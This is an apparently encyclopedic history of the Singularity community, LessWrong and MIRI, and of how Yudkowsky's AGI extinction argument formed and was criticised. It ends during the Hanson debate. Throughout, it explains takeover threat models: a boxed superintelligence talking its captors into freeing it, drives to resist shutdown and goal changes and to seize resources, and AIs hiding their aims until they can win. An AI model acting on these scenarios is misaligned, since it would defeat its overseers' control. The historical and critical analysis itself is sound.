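# How the Singularity Community Came to Claim That AGI Would Kill Humanity, and What Its Critics Said About It

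## The forums, the institute and the terms

The Singularity community was a loose network of people who met on mailing lists and blogs from the 1990s to the mid-2010s to discuss the future of technology, especially the prospect of machines smarter than any human. Its best-known writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of artificial intelligence. Its central organisation was the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. People in this network developed and spread the claim that an AI able to match humans in every domain would probably kill everyone unless its builders first worked out how to make it safe. Some donors, philosophers and founders of AI companies later adopted versions of that claim. Critics, including long-standing members, attacked the reasoning behind the claim and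 sometimes the community itself.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Much of the community's argument was about how quickly AGI would become superintelligence.

The classic case for a short gap comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes every human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this feedback process an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell its makers how to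 keep it under control. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes this condition. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion so fast that people cannot react while it happens.

The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) popularized the word "Singularity". He argued in *What is the Singularity?* that creating superhuman intelligence would end the human era and that no present-day model could predict what came after. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but had stopped short of its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The community kept roughly this sense of the word, using it for the moment when smarter-than-human minds begin to drive events and prediction fails. Others use it more loosely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, uses it when describing a general speeding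 up of technology, which could happen without an intelligence explosion.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would probably count, but a war that killed most people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals reliably remain good for people. Ensuring that they remain good is difficult because an AI that rewrites its own program might lose the goals its designers gave it.

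### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The network grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind, including ageing and death. One branch of transhumanists called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. By then, according to *The Subculture*, the group had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More later recalled that two graduate students had started the institute with no money.

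The institute owned the Extropians mailing list and at first admitted only its own members and other paying subscribers, most of whom already knew one another. The list was busy in 1993, and subscribers complained of noise. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, Timothy May (1996) wrote that the managers tried ratings for posters and their posts, and quotas on how much one person could write. He judged all of these measures worse than the noise. May was not a neutral witness, since he had been one of the heaviest contributors and had left by early 1994, but the traffic did collapse. The list's figures for 23 May to 3 June 1994, forwarded in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (NetSurfer, 1994), show 24 messages from 21 people.

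Around 1995 the institute dropped the subscription fee, and once strangers began to join, it needed written rules. Burch (1998), writing as a director of the institute, set them out in *META*. They banned taunts and "flame wars" and let the institute expel members at its sole discretion, though it would normally look into a complaint first and try to assemble a panel of ordinary members for an appeal. Another notice, Extropy Institute's *META*, described a plan to split the list into an open half for any topic and a members' half where nobody would have to argue over basic values. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the surviving archive at about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Subscribers included Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

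*LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a narrower mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wished to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. Yudkowsky adopted this goal before he came to see AGI as the main threat. He vetted every applicant, ruled out discussion of ethics and of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and referred anyone who wanted to argue about these to the Extropians.

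His next list, SL4, was more important. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, some months before the institute existed. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked future technologies by how startling they were. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* explains that readers find their place on the scale by asking which level they can face with "calm acceptance". About 200 people read SL4 in September 2002, and its chat room usually held a dozen or more. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. The posting rules asked newcomers to read the list for a week, or read some archived messages, before posting, and warned that moderators might send anyone who raised the basics back to the archives. A subscriber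 had complained that he expected a moderator to act like a sheepdog and had found a sniper instead, and Yudkowsky's rules quoted the remark as an exact summary of the policy.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the institute on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, shortened to SIAI and later to SI. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the institute gave its main purpose on its tax return as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It kept that wording until 2006, so for its first six years its stated purpose was to build such an AI, and warning others against building a bad one was at most part of that. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity name, its web domain and its conference series to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and in January 2013 it renamed itself MIRI.

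In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. An early snapshot of the site, which Rice reproduces, lists 21 contributors, including Bostrom, but a later notice, *misc meta*, names only eight who had written at least ten posts. The blog reached far more people than SL4 had. In *Overcoming Bias After One Year* Hanson reported half a million visits, over 12,000 comments and slightly more than two posts a day. He was also disappointed that there hadn't been more of a conversation. He cut his own posts from six a week to three, but expected Yudkowsky to go on posting daily.

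Yudkowsky left Overcoming Bias in February 2009 and used his essays to start a new site, LessWrong, where any registered reader who met a low threshold could publish. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. By 2011 SL4 was nearly silent, and LessWrong had roughly a thousand times its traffic. Of the 1,636 readers who answered a 2013 survey, a quarter had found the site through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky was publishing in instalments. Members of the LessWrong community, who tried to reason better by using probability theory and research on bias, came to call themselves rationalists.

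### The Sequences and karma

The essays that Yudkowsky brought with him are known as the Sequences because he arranged them in themed series to be read in order. They teach readers to hold beliefs as probabilities, to revise them by Bayes' theorem (the rule for how far new evidence should move a probability), and to watch for the mistakes that psychologists have catalogued. LessWrong Wiki's *2008 Articles*, for example, lists "Infinite Certainty", "The Fallacy of Gray", and "But There's Still A Chance, Right?" under the series "How To Actually Change Your Mind". Most of this material doesn't mention AI, but by Yudkowsky's own account the institute grew faster, and attracted more interesting people, once he explained the basics. Critics came to argue about whether the Sequences gave readers the tools to judge his claim about AGI or mainly prepared them to accept it.

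LessWrong ranked posts and comments by votes, called karma. Users could vote each one up or down, and its score was the upvotes minus the downvotes. A user's karma was the total score of everything they had written. The site hid low-scoring comments unless a reader chose to open them. Users also needed karma to publish posts. *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, from March 2009, set the minimum at 20, to be earned on comments, although an administrator could waive it. A newcomer who wanted to publish a full-length attack on the site's favourite ideas therefore had to earn 20 votes from its readers first, which is not many, or persuade an administrator to waive the minimum.

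A high score shows that more voters approved than disapproved, but not why they did or how many people read the piece without voting. Some votes were also not honest opinions of the text. The moderators banned one user in July 2014 for harassing others by downvoting their comments in bulk, and another in December 2015 for downvoting in revenge. Rice records that the site disabled downvotes in December 2016. Scores from those years, especially low ones, call for some caution.

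According to a note in Rice's timeline, LessWrong at first banned the institute and Friendly AI as topics. The ban did not last, but it is evidence against the idea that Yudkowsky built the site simply to advertise the institute.

### Could, probably will, and who should prevent it

Critics and defenders of the community have often talked past each other because "AI risk" can stand for any of several claims.

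The weakest claim is that AGI *could* cause human extinction. Establishing it takes only a coherent account of how that could happen, and many people outside the community have accepted it. In March 2000 an SL4 subscriber forwarded a Washington Post report on Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that robots, nanotechnology and genetic engineering together could bring about "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy put no probability on AGI in particular. The discussion that followed was not especially gloomy. In *Re*, Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a software firm, answered that humanity might extend its control over the universe with the sort of automation his company was developing.

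A much stronger claim is that AGI *probably will* kill everyone by default, meaning if its builders carry on without first solving the safety problem. This is the extinction claim proper, and defending it requires reasons to think that most paths lead to disaster, not just a coherent account of one that does. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early SL4 subscriber recalls that people on the list argued over whether AGI was "default safe or dangerous", and that Yudkowsky took the side of danger. The memoirist came to agree with him and adds that some people never did. Because the claim is conditional, someone can hold it and still think extinction unlikely, either because AGI seems a long way off or because its builders seem likely to solve the safety problem in time.

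The last claim is that the Singularity Institute was the right body to prevent the catastrophe, and so deserved money and trust. This does not follow from the extinction claim. A person could be sure that AGI will kill everyone by default and still think the institute too small, too secretive or too poor at research to help. A donor might also find the danger improbable but the institute cheap enough to be worth a gamble. The relevant evidence is the institute's staff, its results and the alternatives to it, none of which bears on how a superintelligence would behave.

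The confusion hurt both sides, because people could mistake an attack on Yudkowsky's credentials for a refutation of the extinction claim, or a good argument that AGI is dangerous for a reason to donate. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a critical post on LessWrong, avoided this confusion. It argued that speakers with low credibility make their audience less willing to think about existential risk at all, "whether or not the speakers' claims are valid".

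### What the surviving documents can show

The community argued so much in writing and in public that anyone can still check much of what was said. An archived post shows what a person wrote and usually when, though the dates need checking. The index to one folder of the *Extropians* archive dates the last of its 1,633 messages to February 2036, presumably because a subscriber's computer clock was wrong. Yudkowsky's 1999 announcement of his new list gives its opening date as 11 April in one place and "Sunday, March 11th" in another; only the April date fell on a Sunday. The record also has gaps, including one of about a year and a half between the end of the old Extropians archive and the start of its successor.

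Replies are more useful than posts alone because they show which objections a writer had seen and which they chose to answer. On SL4, someone who raised a basic objection might be referred to the archives, and the Singularitarian charter stated that members should not feel obliged to argue, so the lack of dissent in such places is weak evidence that everyone agreed.

American charities have to file a yearly public return, Form 990, which gives their income, spending and stated purpose. The Singularity Institute's returns show what it told the tax authorities it was for and how much it had to spend, but not whether its research was any good.

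Memoirs record things that nobody posted, such as who moved in with whom, what the parties were like and how it felt to be persuaded, but they are poor at chronology. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* acknowledges this, placing the founding of the institute "somewhere along the way" and recalling several famous names from the period without certainty about which of them were on the list. A further difficulty with accounts by people who left on bad terms is that the writer has a grievance, which may be justified.

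Ethnographers spend time among a group and record how its members live and talk, so they can catch habits that insiders no longer notice. Their observations depend on who lets them in and when, and a few dozen interviews in Berkeley may reveal little about a LessWrong reader in Helsinki. Their work can support conclusions about how the community treated its members or kept its beliefs going, but not about whether AGI would kill everyone, which depends on arguments about machines.

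## How Eliezer Yudkowsky came to hold that AGI would kill everyone

As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and he argued for this in public for about six years. Much of his writing from that period survives, and in 2008 he published a series of posts on Overcoming Bias about what he had got wrong. Readers can therefore follow his change of mind in what he wrote at the time and compare it with what he later remembered.

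### Superintelligence as soon as possible

In *Sites*, a November 1996 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his new essay, "Staring into the Singularity". He was 17, according to the birth date in the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The essay was meant to show how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be, and it offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

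Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" opened with an argument about speed. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because engineers need two years of work to double it. If AIs that think as fast as people take over the engineering, the next doubling still takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, by which time speed would in theory be infinite. Physical limits would stop this at some point, and a faster mind is not necessarily a cleverer one. But the calculation helps explain why Yudkowsky expected so little time to pass between human-level AI and something unrecognisable.

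Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled coming across the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of one of Vinge's books. He thought at once that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Vinge was less optimistic. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) lists the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes. It also argues that simply locking a superintelligence up would not work, an argument the community used for decades. It compares the superintelligence to a person shut in a house who can communicate only with captors who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, that person could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set them free.

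At first Yudkowsky was sure that superintelligences would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one. By 1998 he still thought they would be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", since efficiency might require it. He was willing to accept the death of the entire human race, and wrote that his commitment to the Singularity was fairly unaffected by whether the probabilities of such outcomes were 0% or 90%. He had therefore considered the possibility of extinction well before he became known for warning about it.

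*That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of the 2008 posts, reconstructs Yudkowsky's earlier argument for building a superintelligence. He had reasoned that life either has a meaning that any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover, or has none. If it has one, a superintelligence would find it and act on it better than people could. If it has none, nothing is right or wrong, and nothing would be lost. Either way, building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was. Yudkowsky later traced the flaw to an assumption he had never examined, that "right" means "compelling to every possible mind". Without that assumption, a mind could understand human morality perfectly and have no motive to follow it.

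Yudkowsky did fear nanotechnology, machinery that would assemble things atom by atom and might be turned into weapons. *Raised in Technophilia* dates this fear to 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts were assuring one another that defence would be easy. Yudkowsky answered that diamond walls do not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology. He later noticed that this conclusion gave him a new reason to do what he had already been planning.

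*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out a programme for acting on that conclusion. Its goal was to build an AI that would start out dumber than a human and repeatedly redesign itself, and to finish it by 2010, preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky chose these dates as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not as the most likely dates for success. Volunteers would build the core as open-source software, a commercial AI industry would grow around it, and the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would pay for the rest, starting with one or two full-time developers. If American legislation got in the way, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

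The nanotechnological war that Yudkowsky had predicted by 2010 did not happen. This is evidence about how well he could judge when a technology was about to become lethal, though it has no direct bearing on AGI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used his early forecasts to argue that people gave his later ones too much weight. After a long discussion, its author conceded that a second version should either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

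### Friendly AI as a precaution

In 2000 it bothered Yudkowsky slightly that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, even if life turned out to be meaningless. By his own argument, their preference would carry no weight in that case, but it would give them a motive to oppose his project. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute. To address this, Yudkowsky decided to work out how one might write a fallback morality into an AI. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, his reasons mattered less than the fact that he had to think about AI morality as an engineering problem for the first time.

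By June 2001 the patch had grown into the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). In it, Yudkowsky described the course of events he considered most likely, in which a single self-improving AI becomes superintelligent, develops nanotechnology as quickly as the physical steps allow, and has at least the potential for "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He advised designers to assume a takeoff lasting weeks or hours and to allow for no unrecoverable errors before the first version passed the human level.

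Yudkowsky drew on Bostrom for his view of what was at stake. In "Existential Risks", which circulated before its publication in 2002, Bostrom defined the term and ranked eleven ways intelligent life from Earth could suddenly end. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25 per cent.

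*Creating Friendly AI* contains almost the same story, told by an imaginary sceptic, but it did not trouble Yudkowsky much. He replied that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it can tell that the outcome is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood whatever lets people make that judgement could make it too. He expected even a go-for-broke project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would gain little by skipping it. He also thought fear of minds in general was unfounded, because people's tendency to abuse power came from evolution and an AI would have no such history.

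Yudkowsky firmly opposed government control. He thought a committee would enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible to it, and he expected those to be unbreakable prohibitions like the ones in science fiction. He also saw no way to achieve Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up dangerous technologies altogether, because computers would keep getting cheaper until a lone hacker could build an AI.

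In 2001 he already expected a hard takeoff, thought there would be no second chances, and knew that a badly designed AI could end humanity. He still concluded that people should go ahead, and soon. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* is scathing about this. Because Friendly AI had become a contingency plan, he could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, without rethinking the strategy. He gave up the plan for an open-source industry, but the institute still meant to start coding as soon as it had the money.

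### The reversal

Yudkowsky traces the break to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. Its plot depended on a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen by constraining the events leading up to them, with no mind involved. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which also produces intricate results without wanting anything. *My Naturalistic Awakening* says that the story's effect, as a third case, led him to the general concept of an "optimization process", which is any process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

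The change of wording mattered because "goal" had let him assume, without saying so, that an AI would be like a person. If an AI has goals as a person does, one can ask whether it will grow wiser and see that its goals are petty, or realise that its programmers meant something else. Those questions are much less compelling when the AI is a model of which actions lead to which results, coupled to a measure that ranks the results. Such a system steers towards whatever ranks highest. With a different measure, it would steer towards different results just as competently, and it does not have to take into account what people would have preferred.

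He then looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997. He decided that, to the extent that it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have killed humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this realisation to late 2002, while LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts it in 2003. Yudkowsky admits that he is unsure of the order of events, or even the years, that he cannot stand rereading his old work, and that people who were there have already corrected him once. The discrepancy of a few months is unimportant, but he also seems to have remembered his earlier self as more naive about the danger, and considerably less ruthless, than he was. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes his strategy up to 2000 as resting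 on the assumption that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger", yet in the 1998 post he contemplated the death of everyone and carried on regardless.

As a result, Yudkowsky stopped planning to write code. He wrote that he had known in principle that the project could fail, but had not felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He reasoned that being more careful than his rivals would not protect him if the problem was too hard for all of them, and that the only safe policy was not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

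Readers of the post were divided. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought the new strategy was risky too. He argued that someone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and that the careful project was unlikely to finish first because solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Another reader compared Yudkowsky to someone who proposes to write the Great American Novel by thinking quietly about it all his life. A third asked how much these gross past failures had lowered his confidence in his present thinking. The question was fair, because by his own account he had spent years building elaborate arguments for a plan that would have killed everyone, and an outsider could not easily tell whether his new arguments were better.

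### Paperclips, smiley faces and drives

Bostrom gave the most famous illustration of the new view in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003). He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which therefore converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The deliberately silly goal makes it clear that the danger comes from combining great ability with a goal that leaves people out, not from cruelty or a desire for revenge.

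In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) also wrote about paperclips, but he no longer had the confidence he had shown in 2001. He now compared Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". He wrote that people could solve the easier problem by finding a few techniques that worked, without necessarily understanding why, and combining them into something that improved itself. Faster computers would help them do this but would not help with Friendly AI at all. One of his examples of the harder problem was an AI that is trained to make humans smile and ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

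The paper's title refers to Yudkowsky's proposal that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish to be and had matured together, and should act where those wishes agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, handing him box A would satisfy his request without giving him what he wanted. If what people would want proved too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky chose this indirect approach because he did not trust anyone, including himself, to list what is good. But he thought that arguing about the aim was a distraction as long as nobody knew how to make an AI keep any aim while repeatedly rewriting its own code.

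His fullest statement for outsiders was "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2007) warned at length against anthropomorphism, arguing that people evolved to predict others by imagining themselves in their place, which works badly on a mind that shares none of the human brain's machinery. He also explained why an AI might correct its makers' mistakes about facts but keep their mistakes about goals. If Charles Babbage had somehow built an AGI before Copernicus, it could have learned from evidence that the Sun does not circle the Earth, but it could not have learned through a telescope that it had the wrong goal.

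The chapter used a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had suggested building machines that learn to recognise human happiness in faces and voices, then making that happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to act to gain reward, with one particular kind of neural network. He was right that the two are different. He also thought it absurd that a superintelligence would mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person. This objection is weaker, because the AI in Yudkowsky's story could know that the faces are not happy people and still prefer them, if its training taught it to value the faces.

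The last important piece came from "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 conference paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The paper considers a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also have a reason to acquire more computers, which would improve its play, and to resist its owners changing its goal, because it would then stop trying to win. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and argued that they would appear in sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In his account, nobody has to program in a survival instinct, because it follows from having a goal and being able to plan.

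By then the institute no longer said its purpose was to build an AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky spread the case over dozens of essays, and others restated it in their own ways; the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel did so in 2010 in order to reject it. Reduced to its main steps, it goes like this:

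1. Most possible goals are indifferent to people. A mind can pursue almost any goal with great intelligence, and few of those goals give any weight to human welfare.
2. Human values are complex and fragile. A goal that captures most of what people care about, but omits something essential, can still lead to a terrible future.
3. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
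4. A hard takeoff removes second chances. The first serious mistake will be in control before anyone can correct it.
5. So if builders go ahead without first solving the safety problem, the default outcome is extinction.

The claim about indifferent goals is a conceptual one about which minds are possible, so no experiment on an existing AI could refute it. The Yudkowsky of 1997 rejected it because he believed that enough intelligence would bring the right goals with it, and anyone who still believes that will reject the argument at its first step. Even if most possible goals are dangerous, it doesn't follow that the first AGI will probably have a dangerous one. Most possible arrangements of metal parts don't fly, but engineers can build aeroplanes because they don't pick arrangements at random. The argument therefore also needs a forecast about how people will build AGI. Yudkowsky gave one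 in *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008. In the default case he described, the builders have only shallow insight into their AI, which improves itself haphazardly. Its values drift as it does so, then freeze once it can rewrite itself reliably. If builders can steer the goals of their systems fairly well, or if their methods happen to produce decent goals, the conceptual claim is still true but gives little reason to expect the first AGI to be dangerous.

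Few people dispute that human values are complex, which is mostly a claim about human psychology. The claim that they are fragile is more contentious. Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. An AI that shared every human value except the desire for novelty might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated for ever. This supports the view that a slightly wrong AI could waste the future, but it doesn't show that such an AI would kill everyone, and the people in the example might live a very long time. If values turn out to be robust, builders would only need to get them roughly right, which would be much easier, but an AI that cared nothing for people would be just as dangerous.

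Omohundro's point about resources and shutdown is also conceptual, but it applies only to systems that pursue goals over long periods and plan how to reach them. The claim that AGI will be such a system is a forecast. One can imagine an AGI that answers questions and does the task it is given, but has no goals beyond that. If people build that kind of AGI, its indifference to humans would pose almost no threat. The usual reply is that people will want AIs that plan, because those are more useful.

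The hard takeoff is entirely a forecast. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky said that by a fast rise he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, a prediction he was then defending against Robin Hanson. Without a hard takeoff, people would probably see smaller failures first and could repair or switch off the systems responsible. They might still ignore the failures or gradually hand over so much control that they could not take it back. But extinction would not be the default, because the outcome would depend on how well people responded.

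Another forecast was that a superintelligent AI could overpower humanity. This forecast is easy to overlook because the word "superintelligence" seems to include it. *Creating Friendly AI* proposed that an AI able to crack protein folding could order custom proteins from laboratories and have nanotechnology as soon as they were delivered. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and nanotechnology of that kind did not follow. The comparison is not entirely fair, since AlphaFold was not a superintelligence and predicting how a protein folds is easier than designing a working machine out of proteins. Still, protein folding was evidently one of several obstacles, though in 2001 it had looked like the last.

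Someone can find every step of the argument plausible and still put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, because the argument needs several forecasts to be true together. Suppose a person gives a probability of 80 per cent to each of three forecasts: that the builders' methods miss the target, that the resulting AI is a long-range planner, and that there is no second chance. If the person treats the forecasts as independent, the probability that all three are true is 51 per cent. Yudkowsky would object that they are not independent and that there are many other routes to disaster, and both objections have some merit.

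### From research to public warning

For most of the next fifteen years, the institute responded to the danger with mathematical research on how to build a safe AI. The argument reached a wider public mainly through others, above all through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The institute itself turned to public warning in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that this was far too little. He asked for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

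In January 2024 MIRI, as the institute was by then called, announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third. It thought its own line of research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which was more or less the relinquishment that Yudkowsky had dismissed as impossible in 2001. He changed his mind about policy some twenty years after he changed his mind about the danger. He could support a ban without thinking it had become easy, as long as he thought the alternatives were worse.

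In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and present understanding. The book updates the old argument for modern AI, which engineers train on enormous amounts of data rather than write line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are "grown" and that nobody can read their goals off the billions of numbers that make them up. They compare training with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. They argue that training an AI to be helpful will likewise give it some strange assortment of preferences that went along with helpfulness during training but later lead it to act differently. They answer the aeroplane objection by saying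 that engineers can aim at a design that flies because they understand its parts, while the builders of modern AI lack that understanding of their systems.

They want an international treaty that would put the world's advanced AI chips under supervision. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring.

The book sold well, but reviewers disagreed sharply about it. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, argued that its claim that humanity will get only one try at the real test depends on a sudden leap in AI ability. Yudkowsky used to predict such a leap, but she thought the book barely defended the idea. If AIs improve gradually, she argued, researchers can study each generation and use what they learn on the next.

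Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book that safety methods get a single test even if AI progresses gradually, and their MIRI colleague Max Harms pressed the same point in a reply to Collier. In their view, there is still a time before AIs can overpower humanity and a time after. Researchers have to develop every safety method in the first period, and it has to work in the second, when failure leaves nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot repair after launch.

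This is enough to defend the claim that there is a point of no return, but it does less to show that people will reach it unprepared. Slow progress would let them test their methods on an AI only slightly weaker than the one that matters, and a probe is much more likely to succeed if a nearly identical one has already flown. For the danger to remain as great as the title says, something else has to change abruptly at the threshold even if ability does not. The authors think the AI's behavior will change, because an AI that cannot yet win has reasons to behave well that disappear once it can. That may be right, but it assumes that the weaker AIs are already planning ahead and hiding what they want, and that the people studying them fail to notice.

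## The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson over a sudden takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two main writers of Overcoming Bias, had already disagreed about whether AI ability would jump suddenly or rise gradually. After a first exchange in June 2008, they debated the question in a series of posts from 12 November to mid-December. MIRI later collected the debate in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a hard takeoff.

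Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that few developments in history would match its impact and risk, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. But Hanson saw less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky observed that most people who rejected his scenario objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to the word "local". Hanson could accept that the world might change very quickly, but he doubted that one machine in one laboratory would change it alone.

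### Yudkowsky's case for one runaway AI

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection built the human brain and human brains built science and technology, which made further inventions easier but never redesigned the brain. He compared this to a search that leaps from island to island while the jumper's legs stay the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code could also change how it searches. If it were asked for a better way to store memories and found one that improved on its own, it could adopt that method and become better at solving other problems.

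He illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest collects the same $10 every year, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate the course of a real AI this way, and he predicted only that self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code, but this speeds it up only once, by perhaps 50 per cent. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. A nuclear chain reaction shows how little can separate the two outcomes. The reaction dies away if each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average, and grows if each releases 1.0006. A gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, a narrow possibility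 that Yudkowsky called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that returns would not diminish too soon. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and evolution did not need ever longer periods to produce each advance. Hanson answered that the modest difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to establish this, and that if Yudkowsky really had a new result about natural selection, he should publish it.

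Yudkowsky thought a single AI would pull ahead because AIs would find it hard to trade what they learned. If two AIs each saw an apple for the first time and built ideas around it, they would in effect think in different languages, even if they ran the same code. The AGI projects of 2008 did not even share a basic design. Improvements would therefore stay in the system that made them, as would the further improvements they made possible. He also thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that a good architecture depended mostly on a few deep insights, which a small team could have.

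### Hanson's case for growth across an economy

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It planned to build tools that improved one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

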